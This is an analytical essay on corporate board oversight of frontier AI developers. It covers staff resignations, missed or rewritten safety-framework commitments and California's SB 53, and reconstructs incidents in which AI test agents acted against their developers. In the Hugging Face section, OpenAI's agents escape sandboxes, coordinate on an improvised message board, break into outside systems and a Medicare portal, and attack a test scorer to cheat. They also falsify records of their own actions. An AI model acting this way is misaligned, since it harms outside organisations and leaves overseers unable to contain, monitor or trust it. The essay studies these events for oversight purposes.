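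The complaint that Regions Bank's former deputy general counsel sent to its board was far more useful than a letter about the whole industry, although it came from one man with a grievance. He made specific claims about particular fees, which the bank's records could have disproved if he was wrong. An industry-wide letter makes no claim that one company's records could disprove, however many people sign it.

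The letter may still affect what a board has to monitor. When the chief executive or chief scientist says publicly that AI development could outrun human control, the directors will struggle to argue later that they thought the danger was remote. A stockholder could cite the statement to argue that loss of control is a mission-critical risk and that the board needed a system for hearing about it. The letter is therefore better evidence for a claim that the board lacked a reporting system than for a claim that it ignored red flags.

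On the first day, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the signatories, signed the letter anonymously. If staff are afraid to put their names to something their chief executive has signed, a board should doubt that they will report a failed safety test. But some may have signed before they knew that their employer would support the letter, and others may have wanted to avoid publicity.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

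Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, signed the July letter under his own name. He resigned six weeks later, on September 8, and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

Coxon researched pretraining, the first and most computationally intensive stage of building a model, and was not on a safety team. He told Axios in an interview (Mills's *Scoop*, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. The three years that Fortune's headline attributes to Anthropic include his time at OpenAI. He would have seen how the models were built and heard what colleagues said about them, but his job gave him no obvious part in decisions about releases.

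He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Both charges concern what large groups of people believe, and no company record could prove or disprove them. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries the thread in Turkish.

Anthropic's directors should pay most attention to what Coxon told Axios the next day. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared it would later because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation, the most widely read in the industry's history, is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was not already cutting corners. The evidence would be stronger if he had worked there longer.

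One of Coxon's claims would be easier to investigate. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Directors can ask their executives in private how dangerous they think the next model is, and compare the answers with what the company tells the public. They have more reason to do this before the company sells shares, because a company that plays down a risk to investors can face securities claims as well as oversight suits.

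Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. Giving up the money is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show how much he knew. Neither company immediately answered Fortune's request for comment, but two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. A director could reasonably have spent an hour with Coxon and each of these employees, asking whether they had seen anyone skip a required step. Unless one of them said yes, the posts alone would not justify a full board inquiry.

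### Ordinary reasons for leaving

A good deal of evidence supports sceptics who doubt that a safety researcher's resignation points to a problem at a particular company. Skilled AI researchers can change jobs easily, and rivals pay well for them. Leike went to Anthropic, and Heidecke's predecessor, Lilian Weng, helped found a new lab, Thinking Machines. Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's mission alignment team, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving after nearly nine years. He said he had no single reason and thought he could now pursue the company's mission from outside, according to The Free Press Journal. Other people leave because they lost an argument about strategy or dislike a new manager. Some, like Coxon, come to believe that nobody should be building these systems under present conditions, and would have reached the same view at any leading developer.

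Safety staff are also more likely than other employees to hold that last belief, since it is often why they chose the work. A company that hires many people who are worried about AI will lose some of them because of that worry, even if it is more careful than its competitors. Anthropic had by far the most signatures on the July letter, but this does not show that it was the least safe company on the list.

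These points justify ignoring a resignation that makes no claim about the company, but they are much less persuasive when it does make one. Leike may have been ambitious, angry about losing an argument, or already negotiating with Anthropic when he wrote his posts. Whatever his motives, the board could have checked the usage records to find out whether his team had received the computing power OpenAI promised it.

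## Missed commitments in published safety frameworks

A director could check whether OpenAI gave its superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Published safety frameworks contain many more commitments that directors can check, such as testing a model for a dangerous capability before release. Developers have departed from these commitments by missing deadlines, skipping steps, interpreting their own rules in ways that critics dispute, and rewriting rules before those rules would have constrained them. In the United States, such departures used to break only voluntary promises, but since January 2026 they can also violate California law. Directors who learn of a departure therefore have more reason to investigate.

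### What the frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the risk-management group SaferAI scored the twelve that followed on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 percent on a subject it did not mention and 100 percent if it met the highest standard. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two more reviewed every score. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. A company that adopted the best provision from its peers on every criterion would have scored 54.

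Few of the frameworks give the board a role. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90 percent on oversight by a board-level risk committee. OpenAI's framework assigns this oversight to the Safety and Security Committee and lets the board reverse managers' decisions. Anthropic's board approved the framework and received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, but it had no designated risk committee, so the company scored 25 percent. The other nine companies scored 10 percent or less. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit, so their frameworks don't ensure that directors will hear about it if managers break a commitment.

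These scores measure what companies have written, which may be better or worse than what they do. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and Anthropic has since replaced the version the researchers scored. The finding about boards is still fairly robust, because anyone can check whether a framework mentions a board committee. A stockholder could use such an omission to support a reporting-system claim, though the company could answer that its board has unpublished procedures.

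### Missed deadlines

The companies at Seoul had agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI released a draft that month and said a revised version would follow within three months, but did not publish it until August. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, still had not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues compiled their list.

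In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google published the card about three weeks later. It said the first release was experimental.

A late document is weak evidence of danger by itself, because lawyers may have been slow or its writers may have had other work. The delay matters more if the company releases models in the meantime. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, under a framework it had called a draft. The final version was about two months overdue.

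### A skipped step

xAI's framework committed the company to sharing the results of its evaluations, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues note. Nobody outside xAI could tell from this whether the company had tested the model and kept the results to itself, or had not done the tests. If it had done them, it had broken a promise to the public. If it had not, it didn't know how dangerous its product was.

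A director could have settled the question by asking for the test reports and checking their dates. The review skipped for the GPT-4 test in India was required by OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft, not by a published framework, so outsiders did not know it was required.

### A disputed reading

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. The framework commits OpenAI to putting safeguards in place before it releases a High-rated model (Fortune, 2026). The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but was treating it as High and had activated the associated safeguards.

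The dispute is about which safeguards the framework required. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that they included protection against the model itself, in case it deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities, and claimed that OpenAI had launched without this protection. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The model had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and the company's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said that it had clarified the meaning in the system card and was confident that it had complied with the law.

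The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. No court or regulator has publicly decided who was right.

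OpenAI published its interpretation with the model, which counts in its favour, because a company trying to hide a breach would be unlikely to describe the rule it was accused of breaking. But the interpretation was the one that allowed the launch, and it depended on the model's autonomy, which OpenAI tested by proxy and admits it cannot measure definitively.

OpenAI's directors most needed to find out when managers had adopted their interpretation of the wording. They did not need to settle the argument about the wording themselves. If the Safety Advisory Group had recorded the interpretation months earlier, when no product depended on it, it was probably sincere. If it first appeared in the week of the release, the launch date may well have influenced it.

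The same critics raised a more serious question in July, after OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune (2026) that at least one of the models appeared to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. At that level, Calvin said, OpenAI must have the prescribed safeguards in place before it continues development. Misreading this rule would therefore affect what OpenAI may build as well as what it may sell. By then, directors who knew of the February complaint had had five months to make managers clarify the cybersecurity rules.

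### Rules rewritten before they bind

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set out capability levels and the protections each would require, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed this commitment to pause.

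Anthropic gave its reasons openly. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member defended more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, believes specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports.

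A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing puts the company at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage is greatest when competitors are close. Anthropic dropped its promise because of competitors, which is the situation where the promise mattered most. Its argument is coherent, since the world may be no safer if one careful company stops and several careless ones continue. The old pledge was also less firm than it sounded. Stelling and colleagues observe that the previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had developed similar capabilities without equivalent protection.

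A director would mainly need to know whether any model then in training was close to a level that would have triggered the pause. If so, Anthropic dropped the rule just before it would have had to pause; otherwise, the change was a debatable policy decision. Outsiders have no good way to find out, but Anthropic's directors could ask for the latest test results.

xAI's revision is more troubling, although it attracted less attention. The draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version in August did not. Between the two, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. xAI also replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. The company could say that nobody should hold it to a draft. It could not say that the thresholds had never mattered, because it had just released a model that crossed them.

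Google DeepMind also loosened its wording in 2025. In its earlier framework, the company said it "will" update a model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe enough) through adversarial testing and new threat models. In the later version, it says it "may" do so if monitoring after release makes this necessary, and it refers to an appropriate governance function instead of naming three internal councils. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company. They accept that a developer may have found that its first commitments were badly designed, or may have simplified a public document without changing what its staff do.

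A board can easily miss small edits that turn a duty into an option, because managers can present them as tidying up. Directors who ask for the old and new texts side by side can quickly spot these changes.

### Fewer people to keep the promises

OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team in the summer of 2026, and senior staff in other teams each took over an area such as biology or cybersecurity. This did not in itself breach OpenAI's framework. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI described the change as streamlining, and that it came after Altman had asked employees to spend less time on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

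The reorganisation may still affect whether OpenAI can keep its commitments. Under its framework, staff must compile one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews both. If the people responsible also have products to ship, the reports may be late or less thorough, even if nobody decides to break a rule. OpenAI reorganised after the Hugging Face breach, when its cybersecurity testing probably needed more attention.

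A board can check whether the new arrangement works by asking managers to name the person responsible for each duty in the framework and show that this person has the time and authority to carry it out. If nobody is responsible for a duty, the company is likely to miss it at the next launch.

### What California requires

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Cal OES (2025), the state's emergency services office. Its strictest rules apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which sets these main duties:

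| What a large developer must do | By when |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | At all times, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish any materially changed framework and a justification | Within 30 days of the change |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, with summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | Before or at release |
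| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Tell an appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

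The definition of a critical safety incident covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as injury or death caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Engineers may find evidence of such deception in a log file, and the 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. A board that hears about incidents only at quarterly meetings could learn of one after the deadline has passed.

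The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards required at those thresholds, and the governance for ensuring that staff apply them. The legislature left most of the content to the companies. Johnston told Nolan that this set a low minimum standard, because a developer can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

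A company that breaks its framework, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The statute also protects staff who report violations and requires large developers to share certain internal reports with directors every quarter.

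Developers have comparable duties elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also builds on companies' frameworks, as GovAI notes. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

### From a broken promise to lawbreaking

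The fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. SB 53 matters to directors mainly because Delaware courts give boards wide discretion over business risks but no discretion to let the company knowingly break the law.

Suppose a developer's framework says it will not release a model rated High for cybersecurity until an outside firm has tested the model's safeguards, but managers release one before the firm has finished. In 2024, this would have broken the company's promise. SB 53 now requires the developer to comply with its published framework, so the early release is probably a violation for which the attorney general can seek a penalty.

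An employee then sends the directors the release record and the firm's unfinished report. They now have specific evidence that the company has broken a statute, and probably that customers are using a model that has not had a required check. If the directors understand this and leave the model on sale to protect revenue, their position is much like the one alleged against Regions Bank's directors, who let illegal fees continue for twenty months after a lawyer's complaint. A stockholder would still need a loss that matched the warning, such as one from a cyberattack using the untested model.

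A stockholder would have more difficulty with real frameworks, because developers qualify many of their commitments with "may" or "as appropriate". A company that says it may commission an outside test does not break its framework by skipping the test. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a rule has two plausible meanings and the board took honest legal advice about them, a court would probably treat the board's choice like Illumina's decision to close a merger under disputed European law. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint would therefore be a weak basis for a red-flags claim, unless internal records showed that managers did not believe their own interpretation.

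SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can avoid violations by making their commitments vaguer. They can even weaken a commitment openly if they still cover the ten subjects and publish the change with a justification within 30 days.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). If the framework is the document that satisfies SB 53, the pledge to pause may never have been legally binding in California. Anthropic's other promises could still have legal consequences, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

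Older laws can also apply to broken safety promises. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safeguards on models it was testing. No court has ruled on the allegations.

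### Late paperwork or a failed safeguard

Two developers could each publish a model card three weeks late for different reasons. At the first, the testers finished ten days before launch and the safety committee approved the results, but the communications team then took a month to edit the document. At the second, the testers were still working on launch day and finished the following week. The public sees the same delay at both companies, but only the second released a model before it knew what the model could do.

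A board can usually tell a clerical miss from a serious one by the dates in the company's own records. A miss is clerical if the test or safeguard was in place when the model was released and only the document was late. If the work was unfinished, the company put the launch date ahead of safety, even if the model later passed every test. In that case the company was lucky, and the same managers may do it again with a more dangerous model.

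Some cases are less clear because a company can have good reasons to skip a step. A test may have broken, or a better one may have replaced it. Somebody with authority over safety should then have approved the exception in writing before the release and given a reason that would make sense even if no launch had been planned. An explanation deserves less trust if managers wrote it afterwards or if it mentions a competitor's release date.

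The law does not always treat the more dangerous lapse as the more serious one. If Google repeated its March 2025 model release today, it would have to publish a report on the model by the day of release, unless it could show that the main purpose of the release was to develop or evaluate the model. A purely clerical delay could therefore be a violation, while a developer that deletes its most important safeguard from its framework and explains why on its website may have violated nothing. Directors should have the lawyers deal with the late report and spend more of their own time on the deleted safeguard.

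## Incident reports before and after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that can use software tools and work through a long task without a person directing each step. OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the same behaviour three times in the seven weeks before the attack. There is no public evidence that any OpenAI director heard about this behaviour until the breach was over.

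A board can learn more from an internal incident report than from a resignation letter or a late model card, because the report records what a system did and when, and usually comes with checkable logs. But engineers write many such reports, often about faults they have already fixed, and directors will see almost none of them unless somebody passes them on.

### Three sightings in six weeks

OpenAI runs its tests in sandboxes, isolated computers that should keep an agent off the internet and away from other agents unless its task requires either. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, published on August 26, this isolation was already failing in May. On May 12 an agent that could not find a file left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the service became an improvised message board. By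 May 26 agents had reached the internet without permission. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw unauthorized internet access.

OpenAI does not identify the team or describe what it did next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, concludes that staff who saw the message board decided not to interfere, stop the work or tell their superiors. That goes further than OpenAI, which admits only that the leaders who handled a later incident did not know about the message board. The team may have told somebody else, or written a report that nobody read.

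On June 27 a security tool detected scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack software, and saw that agents were using a shared service as a message board and to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents used the service so heavily that it went down late on July 4. When responders investigated the next day, they found an account and software that nobody had authorised, and evidence that an intruder had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. On July 6 OpenAI told the service's developer about the flaw, and on July 7 it restarted its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

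The leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know that the message board existed, although on-call staff had described it eight days earlier. The information did not reach them even though the people involved had closely related jobs, and a director would have been much further removed from the on-call staff.

### From the attack to OpenAI's discovery

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. It announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

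On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff did not yet know that its agents were the attackers. On July 19, a monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored passwords and keys. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

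OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then, Hugging Face had alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*. The discovery also depended partly on luck, because the alert that started OpenAI's investigation concerned a separate attack on OpenAI itself. Without that alert, the company might have learned of its role from Hugging Face or the police.

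OpenAI acted much faster once it knew. It stopped the ExploitGym tests on July 20, reported that all work with the main model's family had been shut down by July 23, and halted training and use of the main model two days later. On July 29, its staff found another copy from the same family running. When managers tell a board that they have shut a system down, the board should therefore ask how they checked.

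### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, says that they "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI accepted that somebody ought to have responded, not just that a faster response was possible, and a stockholder's lawyer would certainly quote it. OpenAI qualified both statements with the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", and neither identifies the person who should have acted.

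Metz and Stone, reporting for Bloomberg, took the admission to mean that OpenAI could have prevented the breach by reacting sooner. That is likely but not certain, because when OpenAI did react, on July 5, it rebuilt the service and the agents found another way out. To prevent the breach, an earlier response would have needed to stop the tests, at least until somebody understood what the agents were doing.

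OpenAI uses other AI systems to read the step-by-step reasoning that its models write while they work, and to flag signs of cheating or sabotage. It did not run these monitors on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI says that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But it also says that it used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the claim may overstate what they would have caught in July. For directors, it is more important that the company had a tool for spotting this problem and did not use it on its most dangerous tests.

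The public account also changed over five weeks. On July 21 OpenAI described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", and a week later it said it had never intended to release that model. After OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had discovered the agents' messages in early July and shut them down. By August 26 OpenAI was saying that the message board had disappeared as a side effect of rebuilding the service, and that the leaders in charge had not known it was there. Such changes are normal in a complicated investigation, and OpenAI published the less flattering version itself. But a board that closed its inquiry after hearing the July account would have missed the late-May sighting.

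### METR's separate findings

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, to examine the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

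METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board after July 8, and that about 700 of these later joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep them all isolated. The report also corrects the usual explanation, given by OpenAI in July, that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. They attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI had not included that check.

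The agents also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records it assessed. A board inquiry therefore can't assume that an agent's record of its actions is accurate, as it usually could with a bank's transaction data. Investigators should compare that record with network logs and other data that the agent could not reach.

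A board can learn very little from METR's work about who at OpenAI knew what. OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13, which left out May. Nearly all the records were from July 7 or later. The review also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, and METR did not see the company's report before publication. METR's only payment was about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted.

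METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Its findings on the agents are the best independent evidence available, partly because they contradict OpenAI's first account of the motive. No comparable outside review of the conduct of OpenAI's managers is public. OpenAI says it is still examining how it detects and responds to incidents.

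### When the Safety and Security Committee knew

OpenAI did not say in either of its August accounts when its Safety and Security Committee first learned of the breach. The earliest sign that the committee knew is in OpenAI (2026), the company's first statement about the breach, dated July 21, where it wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new controls and their effects. That phrase is odd for a statement made one day after OpenAI discovered the problem, and it may have been added later, since the company updated the page. By July 24, a spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the review, so its members knew within four days of OpenAI's discovery.

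A more important question is whether the committee knew anything before July 20. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, wrote in September that it did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures. It asked OpenAI to answer that question in the company's first annual report on its mission. In its technical report, OpenAI describes regular reports to executives during the July response but does not say whether the committee heard about the events of May and June.

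The committee may have had no occasion to hear about them. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. But OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so a pre-launch review would not have covered it. The committee's remit does include safety during development, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The directors would have depended on managers to tell them about a fault in a research test, and the managers responsible for incidents did not yet understand the fault.

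Boeing's managers had to report serious events to the board's safety committee within about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised a similar protocol for its own staff, with severity levels, named teams and clear authority to stop a test. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The published protocol sets no deadline for them to tell OpenAI's safety committee.

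### Did the earlier events resemble the breach?

Under the 2026 Boeing ruling, a warning counts as a red flag only if the harm that follows is "sufficiently similar". In August's reconstruction, OpenAI's earlier incidents clearly resemble the breach, but it is hard to tell how much of that resemblance was visible to the people who saw the incidents happen.

The reconstruction strongly supports the view that events in May foreshadowed those in July. In both months, agents stuck on tasks they could not complete got onto the internet and left messages for one another. On May 13 an agent used a Hugging Face customer's exposed credentials to look for a file, and on May 26 others used such credentials to create pages on Hugging Face's site. The early July incident resembled the breach even more closely, because agents used a software flaw to take control of a system they had no right to control.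 They then did much the same to Hugging Face, so the main difference was whose system it was.

The earlier events may also have helped cause the breach. OpenAI trained the main model during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI found that the model probed its systems more often as one training run went on, and that it sometimes earned rewards for doing so. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the hacking tests. If so, staff who let the problem continue in May were partly training the model to repeat the behavior, which would help a stockholder show that inaction led to the harm.

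However, each event had an ordinary explanation at the time. AI models often find unintended ways to score well in training, and OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has observed. Some of its tests allowed internet access, and some let agents message one another, so a team that saw either could have suspected a wrong setting. An alert about network scanning is less surprising when it comes from a hacking test. Services crash under heavy use, and responders to the July crash removed the intruder's access, fixed the flaw they found and reported it to the developer. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the use of Hugging Face credentials on May 26 with the later attack, and the activity came from unrelated research.

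Nobody has shown that the May team knew about the Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI says only that the team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access, and the other details may have emerged from the investigation after July 20. A fair assessment of the team's judgment therefore has to leave those details out.

On that basis, the late-May sighting was a good reason for somebody senior in security to look further, but not obviously a matter for directors. By July 5 the ordinary explanation was no longer good enough. Responders had evidence that something had gained administrator control of an internal system while OpenAI was testing unreleased models with fewer safeguards than usual. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Together, the May, June and July reports showed agents going from unauthorised browsing to taking over a company system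 in less than six weeks. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, apparently without anyone having connected the three reports.

If a court described the harm as narrowly as Vice Chancellor Zurn did in Boeing's case, it might not count the May sighting as a red flag, because browsing the internet without permission is different from breaking into another company. It would have more trouble dismissing the July incident, which was already an intrusion. OpenAI's responders knew that an intruder had taken over a computer system during a hacking test, and six days later test agents began taking over someone else's.

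A red-flags claim over the breach would therefore probably fail because nothing public suggests that a director knew about any of the three sightings, not because the sightings were too different from the breach. A stockholder might instead claim that OpenAI had no reliable system for reporting such incidents to its directors. OpenAI would answer that it had a safety committee, an internal advisory group and an incident response plan. That is far more than Teligent had, although Chancellor McCormick also looked for signs that a system works.

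The position of the company's directors changed by July 20 at the latest, and that of the committee's members changed within days. They now know that OpenAI's agents can escape a test and attack outsiders, and that staff missed the earlier signs. If agents do much the same thing again, nobody will need to argue about whether the directors had a similar enough warning.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents had also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. The company discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened.

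The June date falls about three weeks after the internal team saw forbidden internet access and nine days before on-call staff let the hacking test continue. If the agents reached the portal by a route the team had noticed in May, a prompt response then might have protected a government health service as well as Hugging Face, though the dates alone cannot establish that the route was the same. The Hugging Face breach was the first consequence of weak controls that OpenAI recognised, but the dates show that an earlier one had already occurred.

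The delay after the discovery is a separate problem. OpenAI called Hugging Face the day it found the matching credentials, but it took between ten and forty days to notify the Australian government, depending on when in August it made the discovery. A company may need some of that time to find out what its agents touched and which official to notify. The delay is much harder to justify if staff already knew this and spent the time on wording. Directors can tell which happened by asking when an employee first wrote down that the system belonged to the Australian government.

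OpenAI's early reassurance was also incomplete. On July 28 the company said that, based on its review so far, it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face breach, though it mentioned a few accounts that its models had accessed in other tests. That may have been accurate, but OpenAI had not yet found the Medicare access. By late September its review had also found unexpected activity by agents on websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A director told that a review has found nothing else should ask how much of the period and how many of the tests it has covered.

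### Anthropic, Meta and Google look at their own tests

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) traces these incidents to misconfigured tests going back to April. Anthropic also halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May.

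The causes differed. OpenAI's agents defeated controls meant to contain them. At Anthropic and Meta, according to Not For Private Gain, staff had accidentally left models outside a sandbox. A company can usually fix this mistake by checking its settings before each test. If models can break through correct settings, the company also needs to monitor each test as it runs and give somebody the authority to stop it.

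The table compares the main dates. "Unclear" marks a date or an audience that remains unestablished.

| Event | When it happened | Who detected it | Who heard next | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents exchange messages and reach the internet | May 12–26 | An internal team, late May | Unclear; leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board | Partly on August 5; the staff sighting on August 26 |
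| OpenAI agents take control of an internal service | From June 26 | On-call staff, June 27; incident responders, July 5 | The service's developer, July 6; directors unclear | Partly on August 5; more fully on August 26 |
| OpenAI agents access the Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI, August | The Australian government, September 10; directors unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI, July 20 | The Safety and Security Committee, by July 24 and perhaps by July 21 | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 |
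| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | July 30 |
| A Meta model hacks a real system | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August |
| Google incident | May | Unclear | Unclear | September |

These dates do not show which company found its own problem fastest. About three to four months passed between Anthropic's earliest incident and its announcement, and three to five months between Google's incident and its confirmation, but either company may have discovered the problem long before it spoke publicly. OpenAI's shorter figure of one week for Hugging Face measures the time to discovery, and Hugging Face had already announced the attack. OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover the Medicare portal incident, which raised no public alarm in June.

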